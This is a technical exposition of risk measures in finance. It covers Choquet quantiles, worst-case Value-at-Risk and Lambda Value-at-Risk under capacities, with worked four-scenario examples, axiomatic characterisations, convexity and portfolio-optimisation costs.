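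For bounded losses, their theorem follows quickly from the general one. The distribution of a 0–1 loss depends only on the probability of its event, so w(A) must be a function of P(A). Because w takes only two values and cannot fall as events grow, there is a threshold α such that events with probability below α are negligible and events with probability above α are not. The rule is the lower quantile if events with probability exactly α are negligible, and the upper quantile otherwise. Thresholds 0 and 1 give the largest and smallest possible losses, respectively, ignoring events of probability zero.

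Fadina and colleagues reached the result differently, by starting from the uniform distribution and rescaling it into others. Their approach also covers unbounded losses. Chambers (2009) had earlier characterised quantiles in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, using three axioms: a form of ordinality, monotonicity, and semicontinuity (a one-sided form of continuity).

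They also show why φ must be continuous. Suppose a rule based on one law commuted with every increasing function, including those with jumps. Let X have a continuous distribution and let r be its evaluation. One contract costs 1 if X is at least r, and another costs 1 if X is strictly above r. The contracts differ only when X equals r, which has probability zero, so the rule must evaluate them equally. But ordinality would give them the values 1 and 0. Allowing jumps of only one kind avoids this contradiction. A rule that also commutes with all left-continuous increasing functions is a lower quantile, and one that also commutes with all right-continuous increasing functions is an upper quantile.

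Without an assumption like dependence on one law, there may be no probability that can replace the capacity, even at a single level. Suppose two coins are known to be fair, but the dependence between them is unknown, and let α = 1/2. "The first coin lands heads" and "the first coin lands tails" both have probability 1/2 under every model, so both are negligible. "The coins agree" and "the coins differ" can each have probability 1, so neither is negligible. A single probability with tolerated level β would have to give each event in the first pair at most β, and each event in the second pair more than β. Because the probabilities in each pair sum to 1, the first requirement forces β to be at least 1/2 and the second forces it to be below 1/2. Chambers (2007) identifies an additional condition under which a suitable probability exists.

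Ordinality also prevents the tolerated probability from depending on the size of the loss. *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinality with a weaker requirement for losses that rise and fall together: if two such losses are acceptable, so is the larger of the two, and if both are unacceptable, so is the smaller. With two regularity conditions, this leads to quantiles whose tolerated probability varies with the loss level, up to a rescaling of the result.

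### Quantiles that are not worst-case VaRs

By the worst-case theorem, every worst-case VaR belongs to the class, but so do other rules. One is the rule that evaluates each position by its smallest possible loss. Under this rule, every event except the sure one is negligible. Its two-valued capacity assigns 0 to an event and to its complement but 1 to their union, so it is not subadditive and cannot be an upper probability.

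That alone does not exclude the rule, because a different capacity might have the same quantile. The lower probability u in the four-scenario example is not subadditive either, yet its lower quantile at α = 0.05 is the VaR under a single model with probabilities 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The smallest-loss rule does fail the stricter test at small α. An event and its complement cannot both be negligible at a level below 1/2, because any model gives at least one of them a probability of at least 1/2. More generally, if a rule comes from a worst-case VaR at α = 0.05, it takes at least 20 negligible events to cover all the possible outcomes, because each of them has probability at most 0.05 under any model in the set.

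If the level can be chosen freely, every Choquet quantile on a finite set of scenarios is a worst-case VaR. With n scenarios, let the models be the uniform distributions on the non-negligible events. Each non-negligible event then has upper probability 1. A negligible event misses at least one scenario of every non-negligible event, so its upper probability is at most 1 − 1/n. For example, every Choquet quantile on four scenarios is a worst-case VaR at level 0.75. Tolerating a probability that high has little to do with caution, so the equivalence is mostly formal.

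With infinitely many outcomes, some Choquet quantiles, such as the upper quantile at α under an atomless model P, are not worst-case VaRs at any level. Suppose this upper quantile were the worst-case VaR at some level β. An event A with P(A) = α is not negligible for the upper quantile, so some model Q in the ambiguity set would give A probability more than β. If A is cut into enough pieces of equal probability under P, at least one piece has so little probability under Q that the rest of A still has more than β. But the rest of A has probability below α under P, so it should be negligible. This contradiction is the infinite counterpart of the failure of the worst-case equivalence for upper quantiles.

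### Sums and convexity

Adding a constant to a loss adds the same constant to its Choquet quantile, and multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the quantile by that number, as with all Choquet integrals. If two losses are increasing continuous functions f(Z) and g(Z) of the same loss Z, their sum is the increasing continuous function f + g of Z. The quantile of such a function of Z is the function applied to the quantile of Z, so the quantile of the sum is the sum of the quantiles, and combining losses that always move together brings no diversification benefit.

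For other pairs, the combined evaluation can exceed the sum. In the four-scenario example, let one position lose 50 only when X is 20, and another only when X is 100. Each has a worst-case VaR of 0 at α = 0.05 because its loss event is negligible. A portfolio with half of each loses 25 in either scenario, and its worst-case VaR is 25 because the union of the two events is not negligible.

A rule is convex if its evaluation of a mixture of two positions is never above the same mixture of their evaluations. Liu and colleagues prove that a Choquet quantile is convex only if the union of any two negligible events is negligible. This condition is also sufficient, because it makes the two-valued capacity v submodular, meaning that v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. If both events are negligible, all four terms are 0. If only one is negligible, so is their intersection, so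 the left side is at most 1 and the right side is 1. If neither is negligible, the right side is 2, which the left side cannot exceed. Under a submodular capacity, the Choquet integral of a sum is at most the sum of the integrals, and convexity follows because multiplying a position by a positive constant multiplies its integral by the same constant. Wang, Wei and Willmot (2019) give six equivalent conditions for the convexity of signed Choquet integrals, a broader class whose members need not be monotone.

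Closure under unions is very restrictive. If the list of scenarios is finite, the union of all the negligible events is itself negligible, so the rule is the maximum loss over the fixed set of remaining scenarios. The Chicago exchange's margin rule has this form. Infinite lists allow slightly more rules. For example, if the scenarios are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and the negligible events are the finite sets of scenarios, the rule is the limit superior of the losses, the largest value that they keep approaching or returning to. No ordinary VaR under an atomless model is convex, because two events of probability α can be negligible while their union is not.

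An evaluator who requires convexity in the four-scenario example therefore cannot use the worst-case VaR. Disregarding only the scenario with the loss of 100 gives the convex rule max{ z₀, z₁₀, z₂₀ }, and disregarding only the scenario with the loss of 20 gives the convex rule max{ z₀, z₁₀, z₁₀₀ }. The worst-case VaR is the minimum of these two rules, and a minimum of convex functions is generally not convex.

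### The cost in optimisation

Because of that minimum, an investor who wants the portfolio with the smallest VaR has to search over negligible events. Once the investor has chosen which event to disregard, minimising the largest remaining loss is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But there can be very many events to try. With 100 equally likely historical observations and α = 0.05, the investor may disregard any 5 of them, which allows about 75 million choices. With 1,000 observations, there are about 10⁸⁵ choices.

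Solvers avoid listing every choice by using a binary variable for each observation to record whether the portfolio may do worse than the VaR there. Babat, Vera and Zuluaga (2021), in *Computing near-optimal Value-at-Risk portfolios using Integer Programming techniques*, say that medium to large instances of the resulting mixed-integer linear program were hard for the solvers of the time. Specialised methods had handled thousands of observations, but only for around 25 assets. Their algorithm handles up to a hundred assets and thousands of observations by accepting a near-optimal solution with a guaranteed bound on the error.

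Because VaR is not convex, minimising risk for a required return and maximising return for a permitted risk can also give different portfolios. With a convex risk measure and a concave reward measure, the two problems give the same efficient portfolios, except at required returns too low to bind. Babat and colleagues show that this equivalence holds exactly where a higher required return always raises the minimum risk. VaR can violate this condition, because a somewhat higher return may be available at the same VaR.

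These difficulties remain when we take the worst case over models. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026), a paper on controlling systems subject to random disturbances, notes that problems with a chance constraint are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. The robust versions are also NP-hard, because each original problem is the special case in which the ambiguity set contains only one model.

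Robustness can nevertheless add only modestly to the computation. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* treats a loss that is quadratic in the portfolio weights and depends on an uncertain matrix. The ambiguity set contains all models close to the sampled data. For a suitable measure of closeness, the program again has one yes-or-no variable for each sample, plus continuous variables that account for the distance between models. If every sampled matrix makes the loss convex in the weights, standard solvers can handle the program directly. Otherwise, the program can remain non-convex even after the yes-or-no choices are fixed.

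The control paper avoids the yes-or-no variables by constraining ES (also called Conditional Value-at-Risk) instead of VaR. ES is never below VaR at the same level, so a plan that keeps ES within a limit also keeps VaR within it. However, the ES limit can rule out plans that the VaR limit would allow.

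## What is Lambda Value-at-Risk, and how is it defined under a capacity?

VaR applies one tolerated probability to every loss. At level 0.05, a bank may have a 5% chance of losing more than its capital, whether that capital is 20 million or 20 billion. Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2012), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, argued that the tolerated probability should depend on the size of the loss, because a prudent agent will risk a large loss only if it is less likely than a small one. They replaced the number α with a function Λ that gives each loss level x its own tolerated exceedance probability Λ(x). Later papers usually define the resulting Lambda Value-at-Risk (ΛVaR) as

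ΛVaR(X) = inf{ x : P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) }.

A level x is acceptable if P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x), and ΛVaR is the infimum of the acceptable levels. If Λ is constant, ΛVaR is ordinary VaR. Lowering Λ can make fewer levels acceptable, so ΛVaR rises or stays the same. An increasing Λ allows a greater exceedance probability at higher losses, and a decreasing Λ allows a smaller one. Increasing and decreasing functions may have flat stretches, and Λ takes values strictly between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

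### Two tolerated probabilities

In the simplest case, Λ equals a below a threshold z and b from z onwards. Let q_a and q_b be the VaRs of X at levels a and b. A level below z is acceptable if it is at least q_a, and a level from z onwards is acceptable if it is at least q_b. Therefore:

- if q_a < z, ΛVaR is q_a;
- if q_a ≥ z and q_b ≤ z, ΛVaR is z;
- if q_a ≥ z and q_b > z, ΛVaR is q_b.

In the four-scenario example, the VaR of X under P1 is 100 at level 0.02 and 20 at level 0.05. Combining these two levels gives the following values of ΛVaR.

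| Threshold z | Increasing Λ: 0.02 below z, then 0.05 | Decreasing Λ: 0.05 below z, then 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 150 | 100 | 20 |

When Λ increases, q_b is at most q_a, and ΛVaR is the middle value of q_b, z and q_a. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, describe a risk manager who could use this rule. The manager has a reference figure z for the capital requirement, perhaps from a simpler model or a regulation. If VaR at level 0.05 is at least z, the manager adopts it. If it is below z, the manager worries about being too lax and raises the requirement to z, or to VaR at level 0.01 if that is smaller.

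When Λ decreases, ΛVaR can change abruptly. With z = 50, ΛVaR is 20, because the probability of losing more than 20 is 0.03 and the tolerated probability at that level is 0.05. The probability of losing more than 50 is also 0.03, but the tolerated probability at 50 is only 0.02, so the levels from 50 up to 100 are unacceptable even though 20 is acceptable.

The original definition by Frittelli and colleagues excludes this outcome by requiring all higher levels to be acceptable too, so it gives 100. This requirement changes nothing when Λ is increasing, because if x is acceptable and y is larger, then P(X > y) ≤ P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) ≤ Λ(y), so y is also acceptable. Bellini and Peri distinguish four versions of ΛVaR, which take either the infimum of the acceptable levels or the supremum of the unacceptable ones, with a weak or a strict inequality. When Λ is increasing, the four reduce to two, which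 correspond to lower and upper quantiles.

One attraction of a decreasing Λ is its sensitivity to extreme losses, but this depends on the definition used. Suppose the threshold is 500 and the worst loss in the example rises from 100 to 1,000. The original version of ΛVaR rises from 20 to 1,000, but the infimum version stays at 20 because nothing has changed at levels up to 20.

Using ΛVaR in practice also requires choosing Λ. *On the properties of Lambda quantiles and financial applications* (Peri, 2020) describes a method that computes a few points, such as the lowest return and the lowest VaR, from a sample of market indices and interpolates Λ between them. Peri's backtests cover stocks that the 2008 crisis hit hard. With historical simulation, losses in 2008 exceeded VaR at the 1% level 11.58 times on average, against an expected two or three. They exceeded ΛVaR 3.92 times on average when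 the tolerated probability fell as the loss grew, and 6.38 times when it rose.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a Λ capped at 1% cannot give a lower figure than VaR at 1%. A fairer test compares the number of excesses with the number that Λ allows, given each day's forecast. In 2008, 21% of stocks passed this test with the increasing Λ, and none passed with VaR or the decreasing Λ.

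### Sign conventions

Many papers compare Λ with the distribution function P(X ≤ x) instead of the exceedance probability P(X > x). Since P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) is equivalent to P(X ≤ x) ≥ 1 − Λ(x), their Λ is 1 − Λ in the notation used here, so it increases where the Λ used here decreases, and vice versa.

| | Tail convention (used here) | Distribution-function convention |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an acceptable level | P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) | P(X ≤ x) ≥ Λ(x) |
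| Tolerance of 0.01, then 0.05 at higher losses | Λ increases from 0.01 to 0.05 | Λ decreases from 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Tolerance of 0.05, then 0.01 at higher losses | Λ decreases from 0.05 to 0.01 | Λ increases from 0.95 to 0.99 |

Liu and Schied use the tail convention, while Bellini and Peri use the distribution function. Frittelli and colleagues define Λ as a tolerated probability, but as a function of profit rather than loss. If their Λ increases with profit, the tolerated probability falls as losses grow, so the function is decreasing here.

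They call agents with such a function "risk prudent" and agents with the opposite kind "risk seeking", so an agent with an increasing Λ in the tail convention is risk seeking in their terms. But the label depends on which VaR level is used for comparison. For an increasing Λ with levels 0.02 and 0.05, ΛVaR is at least VaR at 0.05 and at most VaR at 0.02. A bank that switched to it from VaR at 0.05 would become more cautious.

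### ΛVaR under a capacity

As with VaR, a capacity w can replace the probability. Liu and Schied define

ΛVaR^w(X) = inf{ x : w(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) }.

When Λ is constant, ΛVaR is a Choquet quantile. For a bounded loss, ΛVaR lies between the smallest and largest possible losses, as VaR does. In the example, let Λ be 0.02 below 15 and 0.05 from 15 onwards. Under the upper probability v, the chance of a loss above 15 is 0.08 and of a loss above 20 is 0.04, so ΛVaR is 20. It is 20 under P1 and 15 under P2, so v gives the larger of the two.

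For increasing Λ, Liu and Schied express ΛVaR through Choquet quantiles at fixed levels:

ΛVaR^w(X) = inf over x of max{ VaR^w_Λ(x)(X), x } = sup over x of min{ VaR^w_Λ(x)(X), x }.

Here VaR^w_Λ(x)(X) is the Choquet quantile at the constant level Λ(x). As x rises, the tolerated probability grows, so this quantile falls or stays the same. ΛVaR is the point where the quantile crosses x.

To prove the formulas, let r = ΛVaR^w(X). Every level above r is acceptable, by the earlier argument for increasing Λ, and every level below r is unacceptable.

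Take x > r. For any y between r and x, w(X > y) ≤ Λ(y) ≤ Λ(x), so the quantile at level Λ(x) is at most y. Since y can be as close to r as we like, the quantile is at most r. The maximum of the quantile and x is therefore x, and the minimum is at most r.

Now take x < r. For any y between x and r, w(X > y) > Λ(y) ≥ Λ(x), so the quantile at level Λ(x) is at least y. Since this holds for every such y, the quantile is at least r. The maximum of x and this quantile is therefore at least r, and their minimum is x.

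At x = r, the maximum is at least r and the minimum is at most r. So the maximum is never below r, and it approaches r as x decreases towards r. The minimum is never above r, and it approaches r as x increases towards r. This proves both formulas.

If Λ increases from 0.02 to 0.05 with a jump at 50, the quantile under P1 at level Λ(x) is 100 for x below 50 and 20 from 50 onwards, so both formulas give 50. The formulas can fail when Λ is decreasing. For example, if Λ drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 15, the infimum of the maxima is 20, but ΛVaR is 100.

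### Negligible events at each loss level

A Choquet quantile depends only on which events are negligible. For ΛVaR, the negligible events vary with the loss level x. An event A is negligible at x if w(A) ≤ Λ(x), and ΛVaR is the infimum of the levels x at which the event "X exceeds x" is negligible. When Λ is increasing, an event that is negligible at one level is also negligible at all higher levels.

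In the four-scenario example, let w be the upper probability v and let Λ jump from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50. When considering a capital of less than 50, an evaluator with this rule disregards no scenario, because only the impossible event is negligible. At 50 or more, "loss 20" and "loss 100" are also negligible, and the evaluator may disregard one of these two scenarios. The ΛVaR of any position is the middle value among its maximum loss, 50, and its worst-case VaR at level 0.05.

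Liu and Schied prove a converse. Suppose each level x has its own family of negligible events, which contains the impossible event and all subsets of its members, and the families grow with x. Then the rule these families define is a ΛVaR for some increasing Λ and some capacity.

A simplified version of their construction shows why, if the sure event is never negligible. For each event A, let t(A) be the infimum of the levels at which A is negligible, and let f be a strictly increasing continuous function from the real line onto (0, 1). Set Λ(x) = f(x) and w(A) = f(t(A)), with w(A) = 0 if A is always negligible and w(A) = 1 if it never is. An event becomes negligible no earlier than any event it contains, so w is a capacity. Then w(A) ≤ Λ(x) exactly when t(A) ≤ x. This condition reproduces the original families except perhaps at the level where an event first becomes negligible, which doesn't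 change the infimum.

The same f works for every increasing collection of families, so all of these rules can be represented by changing only the capacity. The shape of Λ therefore has meaning only together with the capacity, just as the level α does for Choquet quantiles.

When Λ is decreasing, its value at a single point can change ΛVaR. Suppose Λ drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 20. Under P1, the chance of a loss above 20 is 0.03. If Λ(20) = 0.05, then 20 is acceptable and ΛVaR is 20, but if Λ(20) = 0.02, ΛVaR is 100. Liu and Schied's theorem for decreasing Λ therefore includes a continuity condition that any event negligible at every level below x is also negligible at x.

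### The Sugeno integral

The Choquet integral multiplies capacities by amounts of loss and adds the results. The Sugeno integral uses minima and maxima instead. For a loss between 0 and 1 it is

sup over x in [0, 1] of min{ x, w(X ≥ x) }.

It equals ΛVaR^w(X) when Λ(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1. To check this, let r = ΛVaR^w(X). If x < r, then w(X ≥ x) ≥ w(X > x) > x, so the minimum is x. If x > r, then w(X ≥ x) ≤ w(X > y) ≤ y for any y between r and x, so the minimum is at most r. The minimum is also at most r when x = r. The supremum is therefore r.

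This Λ compares a probability directly with an amount of money, so the result depends on the unit of currency. If we measure the example's losses in hundreds of millions, they become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the Sugeno integral under v is 0.1, or 10 million. If we measure them in billions, the integral is 0.04, or 40 million.

Other increasing functions also lead to Sugeno integrals. Suppose Λ increases continuously and strictly from Λ(0) = 0 to Λ(1) = 1. Then P(X > x) ≤ Λ(x) exactly when Λ⁻¹(P(X > x)) ≤ x, so the ΛVaR under P is the Sugeno integral for the capacity Λ⁻¹(P(A)). Chambers and colleagues work in the opposite direction, deriving ΛVaR for losses between 0 and 1 from Chateauneuf, Grabisch and Rico's earlier characterisation of Sugeno integrals.

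### Adding cash and mixing with a sure amount

Adding a sure loss of 10 to a position raises its VaR by 10. For ΛVaR, the sure loss also moves the position to levels with a different tolerated probability. Since X + m exceeds x exactly when X exceeds x − m,

ΛVaR(X + m) = m + ΛVaR of X computed with the shifted function Λ(x + m).

If Λ is increasing, adding a sure loss m > 0 raises ΛVaR by at most m, because the shifted function is at least as large as the original. This property is called cash-subadditivity. If Λ is decreasing, ΛVaR rises by at least m. For example, under P1 with an increasing Λ that jumps from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50, adding a sure loss of 40 raises ΛVaR only from 50 to 60. With a decreasing Λ that drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 50, the same addition raises it from 20 to 140.

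Liu and Schied relate cash-subadditivity to uncertain interest rates, under which an extra unit of loss in the future may not require an extra unit of capital today. But cash-subadditivity also means that holding cash equal to a position's ΛVaR may not reduce its ΛVaR to zero. In the example with an increasing Λ, ΛVaR is 50 and stays at 50 after the bank sets 50 of cash against the loss. The bank would need 100 to reduce it to zero. For an increasing, right-continuous Λ, the amount needed is the ordinary VaR at level Λ(0).

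The direction of Λ also matters when an investor mixes a position with a sure amount t. If Λ is increasing, the ΛVaR of the mixture is at most the larger of t and the ΛVaR of the original position. Any level y above both is acceptable for the original position, and the mixture can exceed y only if the original position does, so y is acceptable for the mixture too. Liu and Schied call this property quasi-star-shapedness.

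It can fail for decreasing Λ. With the decreasing function that drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 50, the ΛVaR of X under P1 is 20. Combining a quarter of X with three quarters of a sure loss of 60 gives outcomes of 45, 47.5, 50 and 70. The ΛVaR of this mixture is 70, higher than the ΛVaR of either X or the sure loss.

### Axioms for increasing Λ

Moving probability around entirely above a quantile, or entirely below it, leaves the quantile unchanged. Bellini and Peri turn this into an axiom called locality: if a rule's value lies in an open interval, changing the distribution function outside that interval must not change the value. They prove that a rule based on one probability law is a ΛVaR with an increasing Λ, in the tail convention, if it satisfies locality and three milder conditions, namely monotonicity, a one-sided form of continuity, and the requirement that a sure loss of c has value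 c.

The proof starts with losses that have two outcomes. Suppose a loss is y with probability p and otherwise a smaller amount x, and the rule gives it a value strictly between x and y. By locality, moving x and y further from this value does not change it, so the value can depend only on p. By monotonicity, it cannot fall as p rises, and inverting the relationship gives Λ. Locality then extends the result to losses with finitely many outcomes, and continuity extends it to bounded losses. ΛVaR can assign the value 50 to a loss that is either 0 or 100, whereas an ordinal rule never gives a two-outcome loss an intermediate value.

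ΛVaR violates locality when Λ is decreasing. If Λ drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 15, the ΛVaR of X under P1 is 100. Moving a probability of 0.05 from "loss 20" to "no loss" lowers the chance of any loss to 0.05, which is acceptable at zero. ΛVaR therefore falls from 100 to 0, although nothing has changed near 100.

Chambers and colleagues impose axioms on two losses that rise and fall together, and these lead to the same class, up to a rescaling of the result. In terms of values, max-stability requires the value of the larger of the two losses to equal the larger of their values, and min-stability requires the value of the smaller of the two losses to equal the smaller of their values.

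ΛVaR satisfies both axioms when Λ is increasing. If X and Y rise and fall together, the exceedance probability of max(X, Y) at each level is the larger of the two exceedance probabilities, and that of min(X, Y) is the smaller. A level is therefore unacceptable for max(X, Y) exactly when it is unacceptable for X or for Y, and unacceptable for min(X, Y) exactly when it is unacceptable for both. Because Λ is increasing, each position's unacceptable levels run from minus infinity up to its ΛVaR, so the ΛVaR of max(X, Y) is the larger of the two ΛVaRs and that of min(X, Y) is the smaller.

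With the decreasing function that drops at 50, X has a ΛVaR of 20 under P1, and a sure loss of 60 has a ΛVaR of 60. But the larger of the two losses is 60 with probability 0.97 and 100 with probability 0.03, and its ΛVaR is 100.

Max-stability alone allows rules other than ΛVaR, such as the benchmark-loss VaR, which compares VaR at every level with a benchmark for that level and takes the largest difference. Requiring min-stability as well excludes the benchmark-loss VaR unless it coincides with a ΛVaR.

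### Functions that rise and fall

A bank might calculate ΛVaR with two different functions and keep the smaller result. A level is then acceptable if it meets the condition for either function, so the smaller result is itself a ΛVaR, whose function is the larger of the two at each x. Suppose one function drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 50 and the other rises from 0.02 to 0.05 at 80. The larger of the two is 0.05 below 50, 0.02 from 50 to 80 and 0.05 from 80 onwards, which is neither increasing nor decreasing. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) gives this closure under minima as a reason to study functions of any shape.

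The larger of two ΛVaRs need not equal the ΛVaR of the pointwise minimum of the two functions. For example, if one function drops from 0.05 to 0.02 at 50 and the other rises from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50, their ΛVaRs under P1 are 20 and 50. The minimum of the two functions is 0.02 everywhere, and its ΛVaR is 100, which exceeds both.

Bellini and Liebrich also show how to simplify a complicated Λ by changing the distribution. For an increasing Λ that jumps from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50, a level x is acceptable if

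P(X > x) + 0.03 × (1 if x < 50, otherwise 0) ≤ 0.05.

Dividing by 1.03 turns the left-hand side into the exceedance probability of a mixture, with a weight of about 0.97 on the distribution of X and about 0.03 on a sure loss of 50. ΛVaR is therefore the ordinary VaR of this mixture at a level of about 0.0485. The same step works for other increasing functions, with a suitable reference distribution in place of the sure loss. Bellini and Liebrich credit this result to Wang, who related it to a theorem by Hervé Moulin on voting. Under Moulin's conditions, the outcome of a vote over points on a line is the median of the votes and some fixed points. The reference distribution corresponds to these fixed points.

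If Λ both rises and falls, and its total variation is finite, we can split it into an increasing and a decreasing part. The mixture absorbs the increasing part, which leaves a ΛVaR with a decreasing function. Bellini and Liebrich prove this when Λ never jumps upwards immediately to the right of a point. The same condition guarantees that ΛVaR, when finite, is itself an acceptable level. It also lets us recover Λ from the values an evaluator assigns to simple losses. Λ(x) is the supremum of the probabilities p for which the evaluator assigns the value x to a loss that is x + 1 with probability p and x otherwise.

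When Λ is strictly increasing, a small error in the estimated probabilities does not make ΛVaR jump, as it can when Λ is constant. For example, estimates of VaR at level 0.04 under P2 jump between 10 and 100, because the exceedance probability is 0.04 throughout that range. If instead Λ(x) = 0.03 + 0.0002x over the range of losses, ΛVaR is 50, and estimating the probability as 0.041 rather than 0.04 moves it only to 55. Bellini and Peri proved that ΛVaR is continuous in this sense at every distribution if Λ is strictly increasing. Bellini and Liebrich proved that, under mild regularity conditions, no other positive Λ has this property.

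They also extend the usual score for quantile forecasts to ΛVaR. Suppose the forecast is x and the loss is y. If y is below x, the penalty is the area under Λ between y and x. If y is above x, the penalty is the area under 1 − Λ between x and y. When Λ is constant, this is the usual quantile score. For any measurable Λ, ΛVaR is the unique forecast with the lowest expected penalty, provided that the loss has a finite mean and that the probability of exceeding a level is strictly above Λ at every level below ΛVaR and strictly below Λ at every level above it. Without such a restriction on the distributions, some functions Λ have no score whose expected value ΛVaR always minimises.

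ΛVaR also keeps part of the ordinality of VaR. Bellini and Liebrich prove that, under the same condition on upward jumps, ΛVaR commutes with a strictly increasing continuous rescaling φ of the whole real line exactly when Λ(φ(x)) = Λ(x) for every x. If Λ is constant, this holds for every such rescaling, and if Λ is strictly monotone, it holds only for the identity. If Λ is constant except for a jump at 50, it holds for every rescaling that maps 50 to itself. Converting the losses to another currency moves that point, so the bank must convert the threshold as well.

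## For which Lambda functions does the equivalence survive?

When the tolerated probability varies with the loss, the largest ΛVaR over a set of models still equals a single ΛVaR under the upper probability v, provided that Λ is increasing. Liu and Schied proved that for every increasing Λ and every ambiguity set,

sup{ ΛVaR^P(X) : P in the ambiguity set } = ΛVaR^v(X).

The equivalence is the theorem for worst-case VaR when Λ is constant, but its two sides can differ if Λ is decreasing. The value computed under the capacity v can then be much larger than the value under any of the models.

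### Increasing functions

The first step of the proof for VaR compares probabilities at one level x at a time, so it works for any Λ. The set of levels acceptable under v is still the intersection of the sets acceptable under each model.

The second step requires each of these sets to be a half-line. This holds if Λ is increasing, because as x rises, the exceedance probability never increases and the tolerated probability never decreases. The half-line for model P starts at ΛVaR^P(X), though it may omit its starting point if Λ jumps there. Let r be the supremum of the starting points. Every level above r lies in all the half-lines, and every level below r lies outside at least one of them. The intersection therefore has infimum r, which proves the theorem.

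Liu and Schied use monotonicity at one step of their argument. If y is below ΛVaR^v(X), then y is unacceptable under v, so some model P has P(X > y) > Λ(y). If Λ is increasing, every level below y is also unacceptable under P, so ΛVaR^P(X) is at least y. Letting y approach ΛVaR^v(X) completes the proof. If Λ is decreasing, a level below y may be acceptable under P, and ΛVaR^P(X) may then be far below y.

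The theorem also gives a way to compute the worst-case ΛVaR from ordinary worst-case VaRs. The formulas that express ΛVaR through quantiles at fixed levels apply to v too, so an evaluator who knows the worst-case VaR at every level needs to know nothing else about the models. In the four-scenario example, if Λ jumps from 0.02 to 0.05 at 50, the worst-case ΛVaR is 50, the middle value of 20, 50 and 100.

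Evaluators may also disagree about Λ. Suppose several evaluators each have their own ambiguity set and increasing function, and a supervisor takes the largest of their worst-case ΛVaRs. This number is the infimum of the levels they all accept. The events they all treat as negligible at x form a family that grows with x, so by Liu and Schied's converse, the supervisor's rule is also a ΛVaR, with one capacity and one increasing function.

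### A decreasing function in the four-scenario example

Let Λ be 0.05 below 20 and 0.035 from 20 onwards. The increasing function used for comparison is also 0.05 below 20 but is 0.06 from 20 onwards. The probabilities of exceeding 10 and 20 are 0.08 and 0.03 under P1, 0.04 and 0.04 under P2, and 0.08 and 0.04 under v. The acceptable levels are as follows.

| | Increasing Λ (0.05, then 0.06) | Decreasing Λ (0.05, then 0.035) |
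|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 and above | 20 and above |
| P2 | 10 and above | from 10 up to 20, then 100 and above |
| v | 20 and above | 100 and above |

With the increasing function, ΛVaR is 20 under P1, 10 under P2 and 20 under v, as the theorem requires. With the decreasing function, it is still 20 under P1 and 10 under P2, but 100 under v. The acceptable levels under P2 have a gap from 20 to 100, and no level below 20 is acceptable under P1, so no level below 100 is acceptable under both models.

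If the worst-case VaR is 20, capital of 20 is enough under every model. The worst-case ΛVaR here is 20, but capital of 20 is not enough under P2, where the probability of losing more than 20 is 0.04 and the tolerated probability at 20 is only 0.035. The smallest capital that is enough under both models is 100, the value under v.

With this Λ, the worst-case ΛVaR is not a ΛVaR under any capacity, even with a different tolerance function. Compare X with a position Z that loses 20 in the first three scenarios and 100 in the fourth. The worst-case ΛVaR of Z is 100, because every level from 20 up to 100 is unacceptable under P2. Both X and Z exceed each of these levels in the fourth scenario only. For a ΛVaR under a capacity, whether a given level is acceptable depends only on the event that the loss exceeds it, so each of these levels must be acceptable for both positions or for neither. No such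 ΛVaR can equal 20 for X and 100 for Z, because the first value requires at least one of these levels to be acceptable and the second requires all of them to be unacceptable.

The equivalence can fail even when Λ has no jumps. In Liu and Schied's counterexample, Λ(x) is 1 − x, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The two models give values of 0 and 1/2, while the upper probability gives 3/4.

For every right-continuous Λ that is not increasing, the equivalence fails for some loss and some pair of models. Suppose Λ(s) > Λ(t) for some s < t, and choose p strictly between the two values. By right-continuity, Λ stays below p from t up to some higher level t′. Let the loss be t with certainty under one model, and t′ with probability p and s otherwise under the other. The ΛVaRs are then t and s, so the worst case is t. The upper probability of exceeding x is 1 for x below t and p from t up to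 t′, so every level below t′ is unacceptable under v and ΛVaR^v is t′. Right-continuity excludes some functions that are not increasing but for which the equivalence still holds, such as a constant function with a dip at a single point. The dip removes at most one level from the half-line of acceptable levels, which leaves the infimum unchanged.

Han and Liu give a counterexample of this form. One distribution is a sure loss of 1/2, and the other is a loss of 1 with probability 2/3 and no loss otherwise. The tolerated probability Lambda falls linearly from 3/4 at 0 to 1/2 at 1. The Lambda Value-at-Risk is 1/2 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, but it is 1 when computed from the larger of the two exceedance probabilities at each loss level.

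The equation can still hold for a particular loss when Λ is decreasing. It holds whenever the acceptable levels under each model form a half-line, and sometimes when they do not. For example, if the drop from 0.05 to 0.035 occurs at 30 instead of 20, the acceptable levels under P2 still have a gap from 30 to 100, but 20 is now acceptable under both models, and both sides of the equation equal 20.

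### An upper bound and model aggregation

For any Λ, a level that is acceptable under v is acceptable under every model. No model's ΛVaR can therefore exceed ΛVaR^v(X), and

sup{ ΛVaR^P(X) : P in the ambiguity set } ≤ ΛVaR^v(X).

This bound can be arbitrarily loose. If the worst loss in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, the value under v also rises to 1,000, but the worst-case ΛVaR remains 20.

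The right-hand side also corresponds to model aggregation, one of two cautious ways of using a set of models that Mao and colleagues distinguish. In model aggregation, the evaluator combines the models into one distribution at least as severe as each of them, then computes the risk measure once. In the other, the worst-case risk approach, the evaluator computes the risk measure under each model and keeps the largest result. For X, the combined distribution is the one under P3, whose exceedance probabilities equal the upper probabilities, so ΛVaR under P3 is also 100.

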